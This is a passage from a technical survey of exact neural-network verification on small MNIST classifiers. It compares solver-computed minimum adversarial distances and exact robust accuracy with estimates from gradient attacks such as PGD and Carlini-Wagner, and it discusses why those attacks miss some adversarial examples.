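At the time, exact verifiers could handle only networks with up to a few hundred ReLUs. The network in this experiment was even smaller. It was fully connected, with three layers of 24 hidden units each and about 20,000 weights, and it classified 97% of MNIST images correctly. Carlini and colleagues followed the method of Mądry and colleagues for the adversarially trained version.

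They picked ten MNIST test images arbitrarily and treated each image's nine wrong labels as separate problems, which makes 90 problems per network. One problem, for example, is to find how far a given 4 is from the nearest image that the network labels as a 7. An image's minimum adversarial distortion is the smallest of its nine distances. The published averages include all nine, so they overstate the distortion an attacker needs if any wrong label will do.

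Each search started from an attack by Carlini and Wagner, which looks for an image $x'$ that minimises

$$d(x, x') + c \cdot \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} f_i(x') - f_t(x'),\; 0\right).$$

Here $d$ is the distance from the original image, the $f_i$ are the logits and $t$ is the label the attacker wants. The second term falls to zero once $t$ has the largest logit, and the constant $c$ sets its weight relative to the distance. The attack follows gradients, as PGD does, but it reduces the distance instead of keeping it within a fixed ε. Starting from the distance the attack found, Reluplex used binary search to find the true minimum distance to within 0.001.

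### A fourfold increase

In the $\ell_\infty$ distance, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 problems on the ordinary network and 81 on the adversarially trained one. It finished 35 on both. The average distances were:

| Problems | Network | Attack | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 solved on both networks | Ordinary | 0.042 | 0.039 |
| 35 solved on both networks | Adversarially trained | 0.180 | 0.165 |
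| All 38 solved | Ordinary | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| All 81 solved | Adversarially trained | 0.211 | 0.193 |
| All 90, with timeouts | Ordinary | 0.063 | at most 0.061 |
| All 90, with timeouts | Adversarially trained | 0.219 | at most 0.203 |

On the 35 shared problems, the true distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. On a scale of 256 grey levels, an attacker has to change pixels by about 42 levels instead of about 10. This is an increase of 323%. The paper describes it as an increase "by an average of 423%", but that figure is the ratio of the two distances.

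Carlini and colleagues believed their result was, to the best of their knowledge, the first proof that a defence not designed to be provable increases robustness. The proof covers 35 combinations of image and label on one pair of tiny networks, and for those it holds against any future attack to within 0.001.

The attack alone would have given nearly the same factor, since the average distance it found on the shared problems rose 4.3 times. But it could not show whether adversarial examples were really farther away or the attack had become worse at finding them.

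The improvement was also very uneven. In 7 of the 35 problems, the nearest adversarial example was closer on the adversarially trained network than on the ordinary one, by 12.8% on average. If those seven distances started at the average of 0.039, they fell to about 0.034, and the other 28 must have risen to an average of about 0.2, a fivefold increase. A shorter distance to one label does not necessarily make the image easier to attack, because another label may already have been closer. Still, Carlini and colleagues took these cases as a reason to evaluate defences on many images, and called the choice of a representative set an open question.

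Even the adversarially trained network was not very robust. The average distance to its nearest adversarial example is at most 0.203, whereas Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST networks at ε = 0.3. Their networks were much larger, and a network with 24 units per layer may be too small to do better.

### The test for overfitting

Carlini and colleagues also checked whether the network had overfitted to its training attack. If training had hidden nearby adversarial examples from gradient-based attacks, the attack's distances should exceed the true minimum distances by much more on the adversarially trained network. On the 35 shared problems, the solver improved on the attack's distances by an average of 12.3% on the ordinary network and 11.2% on the adversarially trained one. Over all solved problems, the average improvement was 11.6% on both networks. Carlini and colleagues reported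 no evidence of overfitting.

The fourfold rise in the true distance rules out the possibility that the network learned to resist only PGD, the attack it was trained against. The similar gaps alone would not rule this out, because the test used Carlini and Wagner's attack, which could still have found nearly optimal examples, with its usual 12% error, against such a network. The gaps show that this attack remained about as accurate after adversarial training as before.

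That is true only on average. In many problems, the nearest adversarial example was 30% or 40% closer than the best one the attack found. Suppose the attack finds an example at 0.20 and the nearest one is at 0.13. A robustness test at ε = 0.15 using this attack would then wrongly count the image as safe. Such misses tended to affect several labels of the same image. For the digit 9 on the adversarially trained network, the solver's examples were 21% to 47% closer than the attack's. Carlini and colleagues attributed the misses to local minima. Gradient descent had often started in the wrong direction, and it found the nearest example much more often when they first moved the starting point slightly towards it.

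A later and much larger experiment in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) found smaller gaps. Marro and Lombardi knew of only one earlier evaluation like theirs, by Carlini and colleagues. They used the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues on about 2,250 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they trained three small architectures in three ways: with ordinary training, with PGD training, and with a version of PGD training meant to make verification faster. They ran seven attacks on every image, including one that only added random noise, and kept the closest adversarial example. The experiment took about 45,000 core-hours.

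The closest adversarial examples the attacks found were on average 4.1% farther from the input than the true nearest ones on MNIST, and 2.2% farther on CIFAR-10. A straight line fitted to the attack distances explained about 99% of the variation in the true minimum distances, with little difference between training methods and architectures. If adversarial training often made attacks miss nearby adversarial examples, the fit should have been clearly worse on the PGD-trained networks.

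The 4% and the 12% are not directly comparable. Marro and Lombardi accepted any wrong label, and with seven attacks, one can succeed where another fails. Marro and Lombardi also left out the images for which the verifier had not proved its answer optimal, an average of 12% of the MNIST images and 16% of the CIFAR-10 images.

### The effect of unsolved problems

Leaving out unsolved problems matters much more in the experiment by Carlini and colleagues, where Reluplex failed to finish 52 of the 90 problems on the ordinary network. It mostly finished the problems with a close adversarial example, where the ordinary network was weakest. The attack's average distance was 0.042 on the 38 solved problems and works out to about 0.078 on the 52 unsolved ones. A comparison that uses only the solved problems therefore favors any other network over the ordinary one.

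The rows that include timeouts avoid this selection, but their solver column no longer contains true minimum distances. When a search ran out of time, Carlini and colleagues entered the smallest distance within which they knew an adversarial example existed. For example, if the attack finds an adversarial example at 0.08 and Reluplex times out on its first search, for one within 0.04, the entry is the attack's 0.08, although a much closer example may exist. On the 52 unsolved problems of the ordinary network, the solver's average is about 0.078, almost the same as the attack's.

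This also explains why the solver's average improvement over the attack drops to 6.0% on the ordinary network once timeouts are included. The attack did not necessarily come closer to the optimum on those problems. Dividing one upper bound by the other, 0.203 by 0.061, gives 3.3, but the true factor could be higher or lower.

The same figures give a lower bound on the increase in average distance over all 90 problems. The ordinary network's true average is at most 0.061. The adversarially trained network averages 0.193 over its 81 solved problems, so its average over all 90 would be about 0.174 even if the other nine distances were zero. The increase from adversarial training was therefore at least a factor of 2.8. The average distance found by the attack over all 90 problems rose by a factor of 3.5. If the attack was about equally accurate on both networks, as it was on the solved problems,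 3.5 is a better estimate for these ten images than 4.2.

The $\ell_1$ results show that averages over only the solved problems can be misleading. Over all 90 problems, the average distance found by the attack was 8% larger on the adversarially trained network than on the ordinary one (8.19 versus 7.55). Reluplex finished only 6 of the 90 problems on the ordinary network and 64 on the adversarially trained one, and the average true distances on those problems were 1.73 and 6.36, almost a fourfold difference. Carlini and colleagues disregarded the $\ell_1$ comparison because so few searches had finished. Their proof of increased robustness applies only to the $\ell_\infty$ distance, which Mądry and colleagues' method trains for.

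### Ten images and two networks

The 90 problems come from ten images, and the results for different labels of one image tend to be correlated, so they contain much less information than 90 independent observations would. Ten other images could have given a noticeably different factor. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, computed lower bounds on the distance to the nearest adversarial example for about 100 MNIST test images on each of 12 ordinarily trained networks, in most cases to within 0.002. They then checked whether the same images were hard to attack on different networks, and found that the rank correlation between two networks averaged only 0.39 and was 0.13 for one pair. A small set of images can therefore happen to favor one of the two networks being compared.

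Training is also partly random, and Carlini and colleagues trained only one network with each method. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten ordinary MNIST networks that differed only in their random seed, and tried to prove each one robust on 100 test images, with five minutes per proof. At ε = 0.007 they proved robustness on 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation between seeds of 28.9 percentage points. The networks' ordinary accuracy varied by less than a tenth of a point.

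This variation matters less for comparing two networks than it seems to, because much of it comes from measuring at a single ε. The average share of proofs fell from 81.6% at ε = 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so moving every adversarial example by just 0.001 would change the share by about 30 points. The distances differed by roughly 15% between seeds. This is only a rough guide, because Le and Cao's networks had a different architecture and were far more fragile than those of Carlini and colleagues. Even so, differences of this size could hardly produce a fourfold increase. They might well account for some of the seven problems in which the adversarially trained network was 12.8% worse, and adversarial training may not have caused those results.

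Larger samples support the direction of the main result. Bosman and colleagues also trained fully connected networks with FGSM and PGD on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a traffic-sign dataset, and used about 100 test images for each network. Adversarial training significantly increased the distances on all three datasets. They did not add images just because a verifier could handle them, because that would have favoured images that are easy to verify.

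An average distance does not determine how many images are robust at a given ε. At ε = 0.012, one of the ordinary MNIST networks in the same study was robust on all the training images it had classified correctly, and another was robust on 93% of those it had classified correctly. But at ε = 0.04, the first was robust on 49% and the second on 66%.

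## Exact robust accuracy over the whole MNIST test set

To measure robust accuracy exactly, a verifier has to determine whether each image in a test set is robust, and in 2017 even ten images took a long time. Tjeng and Tedrake (2017), in *Verifying Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, ran a ten-image experiment much like that of Carlini and colleagues, on a network of the same size and in the $\ell_1$ distance. Guy Katz, one of the creators of Reluplex, had told them that the median search with an SMT solver took two to three days. Their mixed-integer solver needed more than 30,000 seconds, over eight hours, for its slowest search. Most of that time went into proving that no closer adversarial example existed. After 300 seconds, even the ten slowest searches had found an adversarial example within 10% of the minimum distance.

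That was the first version of the mixed-integer paper. In the final version, presented at ICLR in 2019, Tjeng and colleagues also checked whether each image was robust at a given ε. This takes less work than finding the nearest adversarial example, because any adversarial example within ε is enough to show that the image isn't robust. They ran the solver on all 10,000 MNIST test images, with a limit of 1,200 seconds per image.

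The table gives their results as adversarial error. "Found" is the share of images for which the solver found an adversarial example, and "not excluded" adds the images it could not decide within the time limit. Where the two are equal, the error is exact. All columns include the images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation.

| Network | Training | ε | Clean error | PGD | Solver: found | Solver: not excluded |
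|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 2 × 200 | PGD | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 9.74% |
| Convolutional | PGD | 0.1 | 0.96% | 4.10% | 4.21% | 7.21% |
| Convolutional | Certified, linear bound | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 4.38% |
| Convolutional | Certified, linear bound | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 10.68% |
| Convolutional | Certified, linear bound | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 25.79% |
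| Convolutional | Certified, linear bound | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 48.98% |
| Fully connected, 1 × 500 | Certified, semidefinite bound | 0.1 | 4.18% | 11.51% | 14.36% | 30.81% |

### An exact result for a PGD-trained network

Only the first row gives an exact value for a PGD-trained network. This network has two hidden layers of 200 ReLUs each, and the solver settled all 10,000 images in about ten hours. The network misclassifies 402 images without any perturbation. PGD found adversarial examples for another 501, and the solver found them for 71 more and proved the remaining 9,026 robust. The exact robust accuracy is therefore 90.26%, compared with the 90.97% estimated from PGD.

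An error of 0.71 points is small for the average over the test set. Of the 9,097 images for which PGD found no adversarial example, fewer than 1% had one.

PGD does less well on the vulnerable images alone. Of the 572 correctly classified images that had an adversarial example within ε, PGD found one for 501 and missed 71, or one in eight. These misses have little effect on PGD's estimate of robust accuracy because most images are robust, and PGD cannot be wrong about those. On a network with more vulnerable images, the same miss rate would produce a larger gap between that estimate and the exact robust accuracy.

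Before this result, nobody knew whether PGD or the available proofs gave an estimate further from the network's true adversarial error. The best earlier upper bound was 15.41%, which Tjeng and colleagues credit to the method in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018). That method is an incomplete verifier that uses Lagrangian relaxation, replacing the equations that link one layer to the next with penalties for violating them. It adjusts the penalty weights to tighten the bound on the worst margin, and it can stop at any time because any choice of weights gives a valid bound.

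For ReLU networks, Dvijotham and colleagues proved that the best Lagrange multipliers give the same bound as the linear relaxation, which tends to become looser as ε grows. On networks with smooth activation functions, their bounds nearly matched the attack for changes of up to two grey levels out of 255, but ε = 0.1 allows changes of about 26 levels.

The gap between the attack's 9.03% and this bound's 15.41% left 638 images unresolved. The exact solver found 71 of them vulnerable and 567 robust. Nearly nine tenths of the gap therefore came from robust images that the bound failed to prove robust, and PGD's figure was much closer to the exact value than the bound was.

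An earlier draft by Tjeng and colleagues gave an exact figure of 9.68%, six images fewer than the later version, with the same 9.03% under PGD. An exact value depends only on the network, the images and ε, so either one of these changed or the program treated some images differently. The difference hardly affects the comparison with PGD, but it shows that an "exact" result also depends on the software that produces it.

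### Three hundred undecided images

The second PGD-trained network is convolutional. Its first two layers, with 16 and 32 filters, slide these small filters across the image and reuse the same weights at every position. A fully connected layer of 100 units follows. The three layers contain 3,136 + 1,568 + 100 = 4,804 ReLUs, twelve times as many as the fully connected network.

Here PGD found 4.10% adversarial error and the solver found 4.21%. It is tempting to read this as a gap of 0.11 points, smaller than on the fully connected network, but the solver ran out of time on 300 images. The full count is:

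| Outcome | Images |
|---|---|
| Misclassified without any perturbation | 96 |
| Broken by PGD | 314 |
| Broken only by the solver | 11 |
| Undecided after 1,200 seconds | 300 |
| Proved robust | 9,279 |

The exact error is between 4.21% and 7.21%, so PGD's estimate is too low by 0.11 to 3.11 percentage points. PGD missed between 3% and half of the correctly classified images that an attacker could make the network misclassify.

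The settled images are a poor guide to the undecided ones, because the time limit does not select images at random. Among the 9,290 images that survived PGD and that the solver then settled, only 11 were vulnerable. At that rate, fewer than one of the 300 undecided images would be vulnerable. But a solver finishes quickly when a large margin lets it close branches early, or when an adversarial example is easy to find. The undecided images are therefore likely to have a worst-case margin close to zero, positive or negative, and attacks are least reliable on such images.

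These 300 images also determine how this network compares with the certified-trained network in the third row of the table, which has the same architecture. Under PGD the two make almost the same number of errors, 410 and 411 in 10,000. On unperturbed images the PGD-trained network makes about half as many errors, 96 against 189. In the worst case, it makes 17 fewer errors if all the undecided images are robust and 283 more if none are.

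The table doesn't show which of the two networks is more robust at ε = 0.1. The certified-trained network has higher provable robust accuracy, 95.62% against 92.79%, but that figure also depends on how quickly a network can be verified, and this one is quick to verify.

### Wide gaps on certified-trained networks

The largest exact gaps in the table come from certified-trained networks at large ε. For the convolutional ones, the gap between the PGD error and the exact error grows from 0.27 points at ε = 0.1 to 1.14 at 0.2, 3.09 at 0.3 and 9.76 at 0.4. The growing number of vulnerable images explains only part of this, because PGD also missed a larger share of them. Among the images that each network classifies correctly without an attack, PGD missed 11% of the vulnerable ones at ε = 0.1, 18% at 0.2, 21% at 0.3 and 43% at 0.4.

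At ε = 0.4, evaluating with PGD would have given 60.8% robust accuracy for a network whose true value is 51.0%. PGD estimates are therefore not always within a percentage point of the true value on small MNIST networks.

PGD would not necessarily be off by ten points on a PGD-trained network at ε = 0.4. The four rows describe four different networks, each trained for its own ε, so the network and the radius change together. The network at ε = 0.4 already misclassifies a quarter of the unperturbed digits. At ε = 0.3, the certified-trained network has an error of 22.7% under PGD, while the much larger PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues still classified 89.3% of the images correctly under their strongest PGD attack. Because these two networks differ so much at the same ε, PGD may miss a different share of the attackable images on each.

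The training methods may also affect the attack differently. Adversarial training could make PGD less reliable if the network overfits to it, or more reliable if training smooths the loss around each image so that gradients lead to the worst point more often. Certified training never uses PGD. The table contains no PGD-trained network above ε = 0.1, so it cannot show which effect is larger.

The last row also has a wide gap at the small radius. This network has a single layer of 500 ReLUs and was given certified training with a bound from semidefinite programming, a generalisation of linear programming. PGD found 11.51% error and the solver at least 14.36%, so PGD missed at least 285 vulnerable images, four times as many as on the PGD-trained fully connected network at the same ε. The upper bound of 30.81% is high mostly because the solver ran out of time on 1,645 images. The semidefinite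 verifier, which this network was trained to suit, certified 372 of these. Combining the two verifiers would lower the upper bound to 27.09%.

### The training recipes

Mądry and colleagues' method, in its plain form, trains a network on PGD examples at some ε and tests it at the same ε. Neither of the two PGD-trained networks in the table was trained and tested in exactly this way.

| | Fully connected | Convolutional |
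|---|---|---|
| ε in training | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| ε in the test | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| PGD steps in training | 200 | 8 |
| Step size | 0.1 | 0.334 |
| $\ell_1$ weight, first layer | 0.003 | 0.1 |
| $\ell_1$ weight, other layers | 0 | 0.2 |

The fully connected network came from Jonathan Uesato, the first author of the paper on weak attacks. It was trained at a radius of 0.15 and tested at 0.1. This gives it a safety margin, because a network that resists every perturbation of an image up to 0.15 also resists those up to 0.1. The larger training radius may also have made the gap smaller. PGD is most likely to miss adversarial examples near the edge of the ball, and examples near the edge of the training ball lie well outside the test ball. The gap at 0.15 could therefore be larger than 0.71 points, but the table has no row for that radius.

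The step size of 0.334 for the convolutional network is odd, because the ball at ε = 0.1 is only 0.2 wide in each pixel. If 0.334 is the actual step, moving in the direction of the gradient's sign overshoots the ball from any starting point. The projection then puts every pixel with a non-zero gradient at an end of its range, so the attack only moves between corners of the ball. The number may be a misprint, or it may be a fraction of ε, which would make the steps about 0.033.

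If it is correct, the training examples were more like those from repeated FGSM than those from ordinary PGD, so overfitting to FGSM is again a risk. The low error under PGD is evidence against a complete collapse, but a milder form could still go undetected among the 300 undecided images.

Both recipes also include $\ell_1$ regularisation, which adds a penalty on the size of the weights to the training loss:

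$$L(\theta, x', y) + \sum_i \lambda_i \|W_i\|_1 .$$

Here $\|W_i\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of all weights in layer $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the penalty's strength in that layer. Such a penalty pushes many weights to zero or close to it. This has a direct effect on verification. Let a ReLU in the first layer have the weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$. If every pixel can move by ε in either direction, the input to this ReLU can vary over a range of width

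$$2\varepsilon \sum_j |w_j| ,$$

or less where pixels run into the limits of 0 and 1. The sum is exactly what the penalty reduces. A narrower range is less likely to include zero, so more ReLUs are stable.

An experiment on the semidefinite-trained network suggests that small weights can make verification much harder. Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of the weights in its first layer and the smallest 25% in its second to zero, and rescaled the rest. The error on unperturbed images rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%, while the share of undecided images fell from 16.45% to 3.23% and the upper bound on adversarial error fell from 30.81% to 18.26%. Removing weights after training gives the solver a sparser network, as penalising them during training does, though the two methods are not equivalent.

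The claim that solvers had verified plain adversarial training needs qualification. Tjeng and colleagues wrote that "adversarial training alone" was sufficient to make many more ReLUs provably stable, and gave the fully connected network as the example. But that network was also trained with an $\ell_1$ penalty on its first layer, so its results cannot separate the effect of the penalty from that of the PGD examples. The penalty was light (0.003), and the solver might have finished without it, but testing this would require a comparison network trained with no penalty.

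The proofs that 9,026 images are robust hold however the network was trained, and its adversarial error at ε = 0.1 is 9.74%. PGD training with a light penalty and a larger training radius can therefore produce a small network with about 90% exact robust accuracy. The result is weaker evidence about networks trained with the plain recipe, which might have been slower to verify, less robust at 0.1, or both.

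### How far the small gap carries

The gap between the errors found by PGD and by the solver depends on how the attack was run, but Tjeng and colleagues did not state how many steps and restarts they used for the errors in the table. They called PGD a strong first-order attack and said that it kept pixel values within the valid range. They used a single random start in a separate analysis of which images PGD misses on the certified-trained convolutional networks.

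If the errors in the table also come from single starts, running the attack from more starts could probably have closed part of the gap with little extra computation. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, using 20 starts instead of one raised the measured error by 2.8 percentage points, four times the whole gap on the fully connected network, though at a larger radius.

The missing settings matter more for some conclusions than for others. A stronger attack that keeps the examples already found can only move the estimate closer to the exact value, so no attack could add more than 0.71 points to PGD's result on this network. The claim that PGD came close is therefore safe. The claim that PGD misses one vulnerable image in eight is much less safe, because it may be true only of a short run. Part of the 9.76-point gap at ε = 0.4 might also disappear with more restarts.

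Rerunning the attack requires the networks' weights. *Example Neural Networks*, a page in the documentation for the verifier MIPVerify, lists three networks that users can load directly: one with ordinary training and the two certified-trained networks for ε = 0.1. Neither PGD-trained network is listed, so anyone repeating those rows has to get the weights elsewhere or train new networks from the recipes.

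The 10,000 test images are enough to estimate the gap well for the fully connected network. If they are a random sample of similar digits, the 71 misses correspond to a gap of 0.71 points, with a margin of about 0.16 on either side. Testing more digits would narrow this margin but would still cover only one network. For PGD-trained networks in general, the sample is two gaps, one known exactly and one known only to lie between 0.11 and 3.11 points.

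The definition of robustness does not imply that the gap on one network will be similar to the gap on another. Whether PGD finds an adversarial example depends on where the gradients lead from its starting points, and this changes with the weights. Two networks can have the same architecture, clean accuracy and error under PGD, yet one may have many adversarial examples that PGD cannot reach and the other none. Uesato and colleagues showed that the attack estimate can be off by more than 60 percentage points in the extreme case of a defence that hides its gradients. The estimate does not seem to be that far off for adversarially trained networks, and the fully connected network is good evidence that it can be within one percentage point.

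## Which adversarial examples gradient attacks miss

An exact solver can count the images on which an attack fails and measure each one's distance to its nearest adversarial example. Tjeng and colleagues used these distances to find out when PGD fails. For their four small convolutional MNIST networks with certified training, one for each ε from 0.1 to 0.4, they sorted the vulnerable test images by minimum adversarial distortion into bins 0.01 wide. They then recorded how often PGD found an adversarial example from a single random start in each bin.

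PGD had a very high success rate when the minimum distortion was small, but the rate fell sharply on all four networks as that distortion approached ε, the largest change allowed. None of the networks was trained with PGD, so the result is better evidence about the attack than about adversarial training.

### Basins of attraction

PGD's starting point determines the rest of its path, so each starting point either leads to an adversarial example or doesn't. The starting points that lead to adversarial examples form those examples' basins of attraction. The chance that one random start succeeds equals the share of the perturbation set that these basins fill. If they fill 5% of it, at least one of 50 independent random starts succeeds about 92% of the time.

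PGD's average success rate over many images does not show how much restarts would help on any one of them. Suppose PGD succeeds on 5% of the images in a bin with one random start each. If every image has basins that fill 5% of its ball, 50 starts will break about 92% of the images. But if half the images have basins that fill 10% and the other half have none that PGD can reach, 50 starts will break almost all of the first half and none of the second, for a total just below 50%. Tjeng and colleagues ran one start per image, so their results cannot distinguish the two cases. They acknowledged that estimating the success rate for each image would take many starts.

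The account also has to explain why basins would shrink as the distortion grows. Tjeng and colleagues reasoned that a small minimum distortion usually means that adversarial examples fill more of the ball, so more starting points should lead to one. But adversarial examples can be easy to find even when they fill little of the ball. If the margin were linear over the whole ball, the gradient would point the same way everywhere, and PGD would reach the worst corner from any start.

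In a ReLU network, the gradient changes from one linear region to the next, so PGD may push some pixels the wrong way. A simplified case shows why this matters more near the edge. Suppose that all pixels affect the margin equally, that the attack moves every pixel by the full ε, and that the nearest adversarial example is at distance δ. The attack still succeeds if the share of pixels it moves in the wrong direction is at most

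$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\delta}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

If δ is half of ε, the attack can get a quarter of the pixels wrong and still succeed. If δ is 90% of ε, it can get only 5% wrong, so an error rate that is harmless on one image can make the attack fail on another.

PGD's success also differed between the four networks at the same minimum distortion δ, so the ratio of δ to ε does not fully explain its misses. Tjeng and colleagues found that when the distortion was well below the radii of two networks, PGD did consistently better on the one trained for the smaller ε. The ratio alone would predict the opposite. For images with a minimum distortion of 0.05, the attack needs half the allowed change on the network for ε = 0.1 but only an eighth on the network for ε = 0.4, so it should be easier on the second. Training for a large radius may have changed the loss in ways that make its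 gradients misleading, or random starts in a large ball may begin too far from the adversarial examples close to the image. The experiment cannot separate these causes because each network had its own radius.

### An eight that becomes a two

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give an example that PGD missed. They attacked the 1,365th image of the MNIST test set, a handwritten eight, at ε = 0.1, running 200 steps of PGD from each of 10 random starts. The network still classified the worst image they found as an eight. A mixed-integer solver then found an image in the same ball that the network classified as a two. The network had been trained with a certified method based on interval arithmetic, not with PGD.

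To see why PGD had failed, Gowal and colleagues plotted the loss over a flat slice through the ball. One axis ran from the original image towards PGD's best attempt, and the other ran towards the solver's adversarial example. They saw two problems:

- The misclassified images occupied only a corner of the slice. PGD takes steps of a given size and then projects back into the ball, so it can bounce between the edges without ever landing in the corner. The step size would have to shrink far enough during the attack to prevent this.
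- Over a large part of the slice, the gradient pointed towards PGD's own best attempt and away from the solver's example. Smaller steps would not help a run that starts there.

Gowal and colleagues thought that PGD's failures often combine the two problems. This is a reasonable reading of the plot, but the plot shows only a two-dimensional slice of a 784-dimensional ball. PGD can leave the slice at its first step, and there may be a path around the obstacle in a direction the plot does not show. The second problem is more serious for an evaluator, who can address the first by lowering the step size. When gradients point the wrong way over most of the ball, PGD can reach the adversarial example only from a small basin.

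Such failures were rare under this stronger attack. Gowal and colleagues also trained MNIST networks using the same kind of linear-bound certified training as Tjeng and colleagues' four networks. They ran the attack on the full test set with 200 steps and 10 restarts, then ran a mixed-integer solver for up to 10 minutes per image. They counted an image as vulnerable if neither the solver nor a simpler linear relaxation settled it, so their results give only an upper limit on the share that PGD missed. The table compares the two studies, counting only images that the network classifies correctly without an attack.

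| ε | Vulnerable images missed by PGD, Tjeng and colleagues | Vulnerable images missed by PGD, Gowal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% | at most 6% |
| 0.2 | 18% | at most 8% |
| 0.3 | 21% | at most 6% |

The networks are not identical, and at ε = 0.3 the second group's misclassifies 13.5% of the clean digits, against 11.4% for the first group's. Still, the difference in the share missed suggests that more steps and restarts would have found many of the adversarial examples that the earlier, shorter attack missed. That share also no longer rises steadily with ε.

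At ε = 0.4, the study's best network with interval training has an error of 10.34% under PGD and a verified error of 14.88%. The verified error is an upper bound, and the solver lowered it by only 13 images in 10,000 from the 15.01% that interval arithmetic alone gave. The 454 images between PGD's figure and the verified one may be adversarial examples that PGD missed, or robust images that the solver had no time to prove robust. Gowal and colleagues did not publish the split. If all 454 were vulnerable, PGD would have missed almost a third of the vulnerable images. For their PGD-trained networks, the verifier gave no useful bound within the time limit, so the study cannot show what PGD missed on them.

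### Attacks that search linear regions

If gradients can point the wrong way, an attack may do better without following them. Since a ReLU network is linear within each of its regions, solvers can quickly find the nearest adversarial example inside one region. This is a linear program for the $\ell_\infty$ distance and a convex quadratic program for the $\ell_2$ distance (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes). An attack that checked every region would be exact, but there are far too many regions to check.

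The two-input network used to explain the solvers has few enough regions to check by hand. The input image is (0.5, 0.5), and the second ReLU is on in both regions. The margin is $x_1 + x_2 - 0.75$ where the first ReLU is off and $2x_2 - 0.75$ where it is on. In the first region, the nearest point with zero margin is (0.375, 0.375), at an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.177. In the second, it is (0.5, 0.375), at a distance of 0.125. A search that stopped after the first region would overestimate the minimum distortion by about 40%.

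Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, turned this into an attack that checks up to about 1,500 regions per image. It starts from an adversarial example found by DeepFool, a fast conventional attack. It then picks random points around the best examples so far, finds the region containing each point, and solves the quadratic program there. Some points lie close to the current best example, and others lie far from it so that the search can leave a poor area.

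Croce and Hein tested the attack against exact answers on two very small MNIST networks trained in the ordinary way. One had a single hidden layer of 50 ReLUs, and the other had two hidden layers of 50 and 15. For each of the first 50 test images, they computed the exact minimum $\ell_2$ distortion with Tjeng and Tedrake's mixed-integer method, then divided the distance each attack found by that minimum.

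| Attack | One layer: mean | One layer: worst | Two layers: mean | Two layers: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regions | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 1.027 | 1.455 | 1.069 | 1.452 |
| L-BFGS | 1.275 | 2.294 | 1.018 | 1.346 |
| DeepFool | 1.123 | 1.606 | 1.143 | 1.595 |

The linear-region attack found the optimum for all 50 images on both networks, taking at most about two seconds per image. The exact solver took more than 1,000 seconds per image, although Croce and Hein noted that their implementation of it may have been slow.

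Among the other attacks, a good average did not guarantee a good result on every image. Carlini and Wagner's attack was within 3% of the optimum on average on the first network, but on its worst image it made a change 45% larger than necessary. L-BFGS, an older gradient method, was the best of the conventional attacks on one network and the worst on the other. In the two best cases, the attacks came close to the optimum on about 70% of the images and clearly missed it on the other 30%.

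These perfect scores did not carry over to larger networks. Croce and Hein also applied their attack to MNIST networks with 1,024 ReLUs per layer, adapting PGD training to the $\ell_2$ distance for the adversarially trained ones. They could not compute exact answers for these networks, so they could only compare attacks with each other. On the adversarially trained network with one hidden layer, their attack found a closer example than Carlini and Wagner's on 83% of 1,000 images. At the extremes, Carlini and Wagner's example was 2.4 times as far away as theirs for one image and less than half as far for another.

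The linear-region attack was rerun on 79 images where it had done clearly worse than Carlini and Wagner's attack. Each run started from the previous result, with up to seven runs in all. It kept finding closer adversarial examples and eventually beat Carlini and Wagner's attack on 24 of the 79 images. So the linear-region attack can also get stuck, and its agreement with the solver on networks with 50 or 65 ReLUs is weak evidence of its accuracy on a network with 1,024.

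### When 10,000 restarts were not enough

A later version of the attack ran on graphics processors, was about a thousand times faster, and could handle networks with more than two million ReLUs. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, used it on a PGD-trained MNIST network from a public challenge based on the work of Mądry and colleagues. The network had been trained using the $\ell_\infty$ distance, but they measured their changes to the images in the $\ell_2$ distance. The table gives the network's accuracy under attack on the first 500 test images.

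| $\ell_2$ radius | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 10,000 starts | Carlini and Wagner | Linear regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 92.4% | 87.8% | 88.8% | 73.6% |
| 1.5 | 88.6% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 25.8% |
| 2.0 | 81.2% | 53.6% | 64.4% | 3.2% |
| 2.5 | 75.8% | 24.8% | 53.8% | 0.4% |
| 3.0 | 65.8% | 6.4% | 46.8% | 0.0% |

At a radius of 2.0, PGD with 10,000 random starts found no adversarial example for 268 of the 500 images, while the linear-region attack failed on 16. PGD therefore missed adversarial examples that existed for at least 252 images. If an image's basins (the starting points from which PGD reaches an adversarial example) filled 0.03% of the ball, 10,000 independent starts would all miss them only about 5% of the time. For most of these images, the basins must have filled less than 0.03% of the ball.

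PGD used 40 steps, each a quarter of the radius, and a better step-size schedule might have let it reach the adversarial examples from more starting points. The linear-region attack has no step size to choose, which Croce and colleagues listed as one of its main advantages.

The result depended heavily on how the network was trained to resist attacks. On a second MNIST network, trained with PGD in the $\ell_2$ distance itself, the two attacks performed similarly, and PGD was better at radii of 2.0 and above. At 2.5, accuracy was 36.6% under PGD and 41.6% under the linear-region attack, which therefore missed adversarial examples on at least 25 images.

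### Misses at the edge and misses further in

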